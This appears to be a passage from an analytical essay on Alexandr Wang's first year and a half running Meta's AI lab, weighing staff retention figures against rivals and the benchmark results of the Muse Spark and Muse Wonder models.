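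Thinking Machines then had about 130 employees, more than four times as many as at its founding, so it must have started with 32 or fewer. If "founding members" means that original staff, Meta had hired more than a fifth of them. Meta also hired from SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. By May, The Information had counted more than 50 recent departures from SpaceXAI, to companies including Meta and Thinking Machines.

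In June Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that worked on the security of AI systems and had done work for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. One of them, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, became Meta's vice-president of AI research. Hale (2026), in *'The goal is not to replace humans'*, says she wants AI agents that do economically valuable work and is sceptical of many benchmarks.

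Song was a distinguished academic who might have been expected to avoid a laboratory run by someone without research experience, so her arrival looked like a success for Wang. Soon afterwards, on 2 October, Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, presumably including Song. Its spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. He said that things had not gone as Meta had hoped, but that its AI division was still working on safety.

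The clash of work styles that Stone described could mean, for example, that the Virtue AI group wanted to work like academics in a laboratory that was rushing to release products, or that it performed badly. Since Stone was speaking for Meta, his account is likely to be the more flattering one for the company. But even on his account, Meta had misjudged whether the group would fit in, and this was clear within about four months.

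Luke Metz joined Meta in the week of 24 August. He was to report directly to Wang, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Metz had left OpenAI in 2024 to help found Thinking Machines, then returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and stayed for about seven months. His former co-founder Tulloch announced his own departure from Meta little more than two weeks after Metz started. Metz's decision shows that a leading researcher was willing to work for Wang in the summer of 2026, when Wang's record at Meta was already visible, though Metz's recent job changes suggest that he might not stay long.

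### How many of the first eleven stayed

Most of these stories are about people who made the news because they left, so counting them is bound to make Meta look bad. It is fairer to start with a group fixed in advance, such as the eleven recruits in Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025. Fortune lists them as Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Joel Pobar, Jack Rae, Hongyu Ren, Johan Schalkwyk, Pei Sun, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao.

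When Yu left Meta in August 2026, 智东西 looked back at Zuckerberg's memo and named only Yu and Pang as having left. The article implies that Pang was one of the eleven people in the memo, but he joined in July, after Zuckerberg had sent it. By that count, all eleven were still at Meta after 12 months, a retention rate of 100%. Yu's departure left ten of the eleven, or 91%, and the rate in December 2026 is the same if nobody else has left.

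These rates are upper limits, because journalists may not notice when a less famous researcher leaves. One more departure before the end of June 2026 would lower each rate by nine percentage points, to 91% after 12 months and 82% now. Including Pang, who arrived days or weeks after the memo, would make the rates 11 out of 12 (92%) after 12 months and 10 out of 12 (83%) now.

About 9% of engineers leave their jobs in a year, according to Channel Partners Conference's account of the 2026 talent report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers. If each of the eleven had a 9% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stay would be about 35% (0.91^11). At a 9% annual rate, an employer would lose between one and two of them on average over the 17 months to the end of November 2026, and Meta has lost at least one.

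Even a rather bad employer could have kept all eleven by luck. If each person had a 24% chance of leaving within the year, all of them would still stay about one time in 20. Their all staying through the first year therefore makes a mass departure of the founding recruits very unlikely, but the underlying departure rate could still be well above normal.

Their pay also makes the figure hard to interpret. WIRED reported in 2025 that Meta had offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years, with $100 million in the first. Stone disputed how common such sums were and said they combined several kinds of pay. Anyone with a package like that had a very strong reason to stay for the first year, whatever they thought of Wang, and would have less reason to stay for the second.

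### Retention at Meta and its rivals

The 64% retention rate that eWEEK used against Wang in January almost certainly came from SignalFire (2025). SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles to calculate what share of each company's hires were still there at the end of their second year. Anthropic had kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

eWEEK applied the last figure to Meta's AI employees, but SignalFire left Meta's AI group out because LinkedIn doesn't list it separately, so the 64% covers the whole company, including people who sell advertising. The firm published it on 20 May 2025, weeks before Wang joined, and drew on data from 2023 and 2024. It therefore contains no information about Wang.

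SignalFire (2026) found that hiring across the technology industry had stalled at 75% of its pre-pandemic level. Nine percent of engineers left their jobs, compared with 13% of people in sales and design. These industry averages can't replace a new ranking of the laboratories, because laboratory staff receive far more job offers than most engineers do.

The comparable date for the eleven recruits is the end of June 2027. The group is so small that two people could move its retention rate from the bottom of SignalFire's ranking to the top. If seven are still at Meta on that date, the rate will be 64%, the same as Meta's in the ranking. If nine are, it will be 82%, slightly better than Anthropic's.

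Zeki Data, a British company, made a more recent comparison by studying 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people joined each company for every one who left.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, published 2025) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
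| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

Zeki's ratio favours companies that are growing fast. A laboratory of 1,000 researchers that loses 100 and hires 300 has a ratio of 3 to 1, while one of the same size that loses 100 and hires 1,000 has a ratio of 10 to 1, although both have lost 10% of their people. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152%, which explains much of their lead. Meta's figure also covers all of 2025, and Wang was there for little more than half of it. Still, Meta gained three people for each one it lost, which is hard to reconcile with an exodus.

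Zeki's figures also exclude managers and executives, so they wouldn't include every senior departure. Zeki relies on public information, so it may miss people who say little about their jobs online.

Another figure, attributed to alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, puts Meta's losses at more than 200 known researchers. Its significance depends on the period it covers and on who counts as a researcher. If Wang's division employed 3,000 people and lost 200 in a year, the rate would be 7%, lower than the average for engineers. But it would be a severe loss for FAIR if most of the 200 came from there. The figure also leaves out arrivals, so on its own it isn't enough to tell whether Meta's research staff shrank.

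Google's staff departures in 2026 were at least as striking as Meta's. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Two more members of Jumper's protein-folding team soon followed him. In August, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, left after 27 years and founded a start-up with three other senior researchers. The same day, Hassabis announced that he would give up daily control of Google DeepMind and become its chairman.

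According to Zeki, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left. The paper appeared in 2021, so the loss is about 11% a year over five years, only slightly above the average for engineers, though Nolan calls the losses heavy. Laboratories worry about who is leaving because a few exceptional people can matter more than the overall rate.

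Thinking Machines had even more trouble keeping people. In January 2026 two of its co-founders, Metz and Barret Zoph, went back to OpenAI, and at least two more researchers were leaving within days, according to Fortune (2026). Lilian Weng later became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role was affecting her health, and days later The Information reported that she too was returning to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists Meta as one of several companies that struggled to keep people.

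OpenAI gained from many of these moves, but it also lost people. Meta hired more than 20 of its staff in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said then that it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home", and OpenAI began adjusting its pay, according to Goldman. In August 2026 Metz left for Meta and Zoph for Google, each after about seven months back at OpenAI, a stay similar in length to Pang's at Meta.

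### Which departures can be traced to Wang

None of the best-known recruits who left in 2026 publicly blamed Wang, and Yu spoke warmly of setting up a laboratory with him. This is weak evidence in Wang's favour. LeCun's farewell in November 2025 was friendly too, but he criticised Wang within weeks. Yu was about to found a company, and people who are about to raise money or hire former colleagues have good reasons to be polite.

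Most of the moves also have ordinary explanations. Axios lists money, computing power, influence over what a laboratory builds, and the freedom to choose a technical approach. Researchers also want shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. Some fear that AI will soon automate part of their work, so they want to earn as much as possible before then. Meta could offer money and computing power, but it could not offer shares ahead of a public listing because it had been public since 2012.

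Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because one of the world's most respected scientists ran it until August, and its researchers left for many of the same reasons as FAIR's. Current and former staff told Nolan they were frustrated with Google's position in the race and with a shift from open-ended science to improving Gemini. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," one former engineer said, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." In 2025 DeepMind also began reviewing papers more strictly and delaying some of them by six months.

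Hassabis knew what attracts and repels researchers, yet he made changes that drove some of them away, probably because Google needed to compete with OpenAI. Zuckerberg put FAIR under similar pressure. A better-qualified head would have faced the same demand for products, so it is hard to argue that FAIR's researchers would have stayed if someone with a doctorate had been in charge.

Wang bears some responsibility for FAIR's losses, since he contributed to any 2026 departures caused by his reorganisation or the October 2025 job cuts. But his lack of research experience is to blame only if an experienced researcher in his position would have decided differently, and DeepMind's example makes that doubtful.

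The transfers to data labelling look more like the sort of mistake LeCun had in mind. Whoever planned them seems not to have realised how much good engineers would hate them, or not to have cared. Wang is an obvious suspect, since he built a company on data labelling and his laboratory needed the data. But Gergely doesn't say who ordered the transfers, and a decision affecting at least a fifth of Meta's software engineers would almost certainly have needed Zuckerberg's approval. It is also more natural to hold Zuckerberg, rather than Wang, responsible for laying off a tenth of the company.

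The failed Virtue AI arrangement is probably the clearest mark against Wang's division in 2026. Meta chose these researchers, gave one of them a senior title, and then decided it couldn't work with them. Someone who had spent years in universities might have foreseen a clash of work styles, although Zhao and the other scientists around Wang evidently didn't prevent it.

However, researchers kept choosing to work for Wang. Of the people in Zeki's study who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 21% went to Meta, second only to the 25% who went to Anthropic and ahead of the 14% who went to OpenAI. The large sums Meta offered surely had a lot to do with it. But these people could have had well-paid jobs almost anywhere, and by then they had had a year to ask friends at Meta what Wang was like.

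## What Meta released under Wang in 2026

LeCun never predicted that Wang's team would fail to build a good language model. His remarks about Wang's inexperience, the coming departures and the limits of LLMs could be true even if the laboratory built an excellent chatbot. Good models would mainly show that a very well-funded team, with Shengjia Zhao as its chief scientist, could build them despite Wang's inexperience. Wang would have had more trouble explaining bad models, because Zuckerberg had given him almost everything a laboratory needs.

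Meta's releases are relevant to LeCun's more general claim that companies fall behind when they stick to "safe and proved" ideas, as he thought the Llama 4 teams had. Wang's team was also building LLMs, apparently with methods that rivals had already shown to work, so by LeCun's reasoning it should have struggled to catch up.

### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. In Meta's own tests, it competed with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tasks but did not beat them across the board. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that the model seemed to make Meta competitive again if independent testers could confirm the results, a sensible condition after the Llama 4 episode.

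Artificial Analysis, which had early access from Meta but ran its own tests, largely confirmed them the same day. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 on the firm's Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on the same scale. (Maverick's score of 49 in 2025 came from an older version of the index. The firm replaces its tests as models improve, so scores are comparable only within one version.) Some of the jump came from Muse Spark being a reasoning model, which Maverick was not.

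Muse Spark also used fewer tokens, 58 million to complete the index against 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Meta penalised the model for long reasoning during training, and it learned to shorten its reasoning, then lengthen it again on problems where that helped. Meta also enlisted more than 1,000 physicians to help prepare examples for training the model on health questions. Wang's years at Scale were directly useful for this work, which is a form of expert data labelling.

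Muse Spark was weaker at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. On Artificial Analysis's test of realistic office tasks, it had a rating of 1427 and GPT-5.4 had 1676. If these ratings work like LMArena's, Muse Spark would have beaten GPT-5.4 in about 19% of comparisons. Meta acknowledged gaps in both agentic work and coding.

Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark was closed, so nobody outside Meta could download it. Less than two months earlier, in New Delhi, Wang had argued for open-source AI. LeCun supports open models, but according to Wang, he still congratulated the team on the launch.

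### The verdict after a year

By June 2026 Wang had been at Meta for a year. The Financial Times, in an article that Ars Technica republished, called Muse Spark Meta's "most credible AI model yet" but said Wang had only "begun to eke out results". He had also faced early difficulties in research and struggled with the internal politics of a very large company.

Current and former employees complained mostly about Wang's leadership, including his frenetic style and how he handled credit for Muse Spark. Some also doubted that Meta could become a leader in AI under him, and its next few releases were a fairly early test of that prediction.

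Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, was warmer about Wang that July in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. "I've loved working with him," he said, adding that he had already learned a lot from him. The praise carries some weight because Wang had reportedly disagreed with Bosworth the previous autumn, although executives rarely criticise each other on podcasts. Bosworth was less flattering about the models. He was confident that Meta was "going to be where we need to be", which implies that it wasn't there yet, and he confirmed that its developers still used models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI alongside its own.

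### Three updates in two months

On 9 July, the day Kantrowitz published the interview, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave it 51 on a revised index, on which the April model scored 43 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60. Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task on the index, roughly a third as much as GPT-5.4, which also scored 51.

It also came first on MCP Atlas, a test of how well models use tools, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Scale AI runs that leaderboard, and Meta owns nearly half of Scale, so this result deserves less weight than those from Artificial Analysis, even if Scale ran the test honestly.

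Muse Spark 1.2 followed in early August. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) ranked Meta level with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for third place among American laboratories. The model had improved most at office tasks, where its rating rose by 260 points in a month. On a test of factual knowledge, it tried to answer 67% of the questions, down from 95% for the April model. It made up fewer answers but also got fewer right, 38% compared with 45%. This is probably a good trade-off for a personal assistant, since a confident wrong answer about a flight or a medicine can do more harm than no answer.

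Meta came close to the leaders with its next update, on 2 September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) carries the headline "Meta reaches the frontier". The generally available version scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at little more than half the cost per task. A version that Meta gave only to selected partners scored 62. Unlike with Llama 4, readers could easily tell the two versions apart, because Artificial Analysis tested both and labelled them clearly.

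| Model | Month (2026) | Index score | Highest score then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (general release) | September | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 56 | 58 | 2 |

Artificial Analysis changed the index during these months, so scores in different rows aren't comparable, and the gaps between Meta and the leader are only roughly comparable. Still, Meta came closer to the leader with each release, even as the leaders improved.

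Other laboratories were also catching up. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z AI had all come within ten points of first place since early June. The four had very different leaders, and the Chinese companies had far less money than Meta. This suggests that any competent laboratory with enough computing power could by then catch up on benchmarks. Wang deserves credit for running a competent laboratory, which Meta arguably did not have in 2025, but the results don't show that he was unusually good at it.

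Meta's 2026 releases count against LeCun's explanation of Llama 4, at least over a year or so, because Meta closed most of the gap with its competitors without abandoning LLMs. LeCun could reply that his argument was about moving ahead of competitors, and that following them will work only until they run out of ideas.

### The Muse assistant

Meta launched its personal assistant, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Muse is an agent meant to carry out errands as well as answer questions. According to Witman, Wang uses it to search for obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan, and Zuckerberg has it coach his martial arts between rounds. Muse quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, with about 2.5 million downloads in two weeks.

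Zuckerberg told analysts on the call covered in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. Not everyone with an account is necessarily a regular user, and Meta can advertise a new app to the 3.64 billion people who use its other services every day, so 10 million was much easier to reach than it would have been for a start-up with the same product. But Meta's own chatbot had the same advantage for years without causing this kind of excitement, so people evidently liked something about Muse itself.

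It's difficult to say how much of that was due to the model. Bosworth had argued in July that consumers would soon stop caring which model they used, and that the product and its distribution would matter more. Nat Friedman's group was responsible for products, while Wang led the laboratory that trained the models. But according to Wang, the team held Muse back until its model was ready, so the assistant's success is better evidence of his judgement about what to build and when to release it than of his scientific ability.

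### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

On 12 October Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder, and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", implying that Meta's earlier models had not reached that level. The term is loose, and Artificial Analysis had already applied it to Muse Spark in April.

Meta says in its announcement of Muse Wonder that it trained both versions at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. The company emphasises "Active Memory", the model's ability to remember useful facts about a person across conversations, and "Active Focus", its ability to keep working on a long task when its first approach fails. Both matter for an assistant like Muse. Meta planned to switch the Muse app to the new model soon after the announcement, beginning with paying subscribers, so the app's early success came before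 the switch.

*Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index. The model tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. This was Meta's best independent result under Wang, but Meta offered Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding product, Muse Code. Other developers could buy access to the ordinary Muse Wonder for $4 per million input tokens, more than three times the price of Muse Spark.

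Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, returning to the open models it had seemed to abandon in April. The model has 816 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 42 billion of them, about 5%, for each token, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests. A computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory, which takes roughly 816 gigabytes at one byte each, so mainly companies and universities with powerful hardware can run it.

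It faced strong competition almost immediately. On 23 October, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered Artificial Analysis's index in fourth place, and the firm expected it to lead the open models. Meta's strongest models remained closed.

### The doubts about Muse Wonder

BridgeMind, a community of software developers, asked Muse Wonder to program a three-dimensional lava lamp with a clear glass case, moving lava and realistic lighting, but the model produced a red cylinder. BridgeMind accused Meta of "benchmaxxing", which means training a model to do well on popular tests at the expense of its other abilities.

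*Muse Wonder 建模大翻车* (Zheng Jiamei, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Wang replied that his team hadn't explicitly trained the model on 3D demonstrations and perhaps should have, but he still encouraged developers to try it for coding. His candid answer fits LeCun's remark that Wang knows what he doesn't know.

Zheng offers a plausible explanation for the failure. A coding model learns largely by trial and error, with feedback from software that checks whether a program runs and passes its tests. But a program that draws a lava lamp can run without errors and still draw the wrong thing. To correct the drawing, the model has to look at the picture, recognise what is wrong and work out which lines of code to change, and training on ordinary programming tasks doesn't teach that very well.

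The red cylinder is a single result and can't establish that Meta trained its model for the tests. BridgeMind had used the ordinary Muse Wonder, while some of Meta's most impressive scores came from Muse Wonder Full. Meta's technical documentation had also listed 3D tasks as a known weakness. But Meta's announcement included a demonstration of a playable 3D kitchen game that Muse Wonder built, so readers who skipped the documentation had some reason to expect the model to produce a decent lamp.

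A separate problem is that Meta's comparison with rival models on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, doesn't isolate the quality of the models. Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5, but an agent's score on such a test depends partly on its "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its progress and helps it recover from errors. Meta ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in their makers' own harnesses, so the test compared whole products, which is useful to someone choosing one to buy. Meta disclosed the different harnesses, a clear improvement on its handling of Llama 4.

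Meta's claim to lead on memory is weaker. Muse Wonder scored 85.6 on MemoryBench and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), from a largely automated website that audits claims about AI, points out that Meta built the test and didn't say how many questions it has. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be around ten points, and the lead could easily be luck. With 1,000, it would be about three points, and the lead would probably be real. The website couldn't run its own test of Muse Wonder.

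Meta had anticipated the charge of benchmaxxing. Its researchers compared Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on the kinds of task they had concentrated on in the later stages of training and on kinds they had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark's results would have predicted for a model with its score on the familiar ones. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder's larger underlying model. The method is reasonable, but Meta chose the tasks and included only its own models. The experiment therefore shows that Muse Wonder generalises better than Muse Spark, but not how it compares with Claude or GPT-6.

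A later result gives the sceptics some support, at least about Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index after September, and the current version has nine evaluations, including new tests of office work and automation. Muse Spark 1.3 came within four points of the leader in September, but its Artificial Analysis page now lists a score of 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models. Some of those models are newer, which partly explains the fall. But if Muse Spark's makers had concentrated too much on established tests, one would expect it to do well on those and poorly on new ones. It would be fairer to check whether other leading models from September fell as far.

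Muse Wonder Full has also slipped to third at best on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November, five weeks after Meta released its model. Every laboratory's models get overtaken, and Meta had responded to its rivals about once a month since July.

### What it cost

Wang has said that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, repeatedly took him aside at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025, when his team hadn't yet released anything. "I really need to impress on you that this model has to work," she told him, as Witman quotes it. She said Meta would be fine if the model was good.

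Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly to build AI infrastructure. It forecast $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026, and raised the lower end to $135 billion on 21 October, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The $14.3 billion Meta paid for its stake in Scale, which had seemed an extraordinary price for Wang, is about a tenth of the 2026 forecast.

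In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion, more than half of its revenue. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier. Legal settlements as well as AI spending strained Meta's finances. To keep paying for AI, Meta said it would move money out of its virtual reality business and create a new class of shares.

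Zuckerberg told investors that "our investments are paying off". Revenue had grown by 26%, but Meta earns nearly all of it from advertising, and Muse was six weeks old. The share price had risen only 5.7% since the start of the year, so investors apparently weren't fully convinced. It is fairer to say that Wang's models had passed Li's first test, by being good, but that nobody could yet tell whether they would earn back what Meta had spent. Meta could use the data centres for its other services, so they would keep some of their value even if the models disappointed.

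The spending also makes Wang harder to judge. S&P Global expected the technology industry to invest $790 billion in infrastructure in 2026, and Meta accounted for more than a sixth of that. A laboratory with so much computing power ought to produce models that are among the best. But Meta was also rich in 2025, and Llama 4 was still a disappointment.

### Wang's standing in late 2026

By October 2026, ten months after reports of friction between Wang and Zuckerberg, the Financial Times was describing Wang as a possible successor to Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg was 42 and controlled most of the votes at Meta, so he had no need to choose a successor soon. The suggestion is better evidence that people now rated Wang highly than that anyone planned to promote him.

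The Wall Street Journal's profile *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), published in Hebrew by the Israeli newspaper Globes on 10 October, credits Wang with taking Muse to the top of the charts and returning Meta to the AI race, but says he stirred resentment among Meta's employees in the process. Meta employed 66,775 people at the end of September, 15% fewer than a year earlier. Some of those who remained presumably resented Wang for cuts and transfers that were mostly Zuckerberg's decisions, but the complaint about credit for Muse Spark concerned Wang's own conduct.

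Jiahui Yu and Andrew Tulloch, two of the recruits who had helped build these models, had also left by then. Wang's reputation improved almost entirely because of the models and the app.
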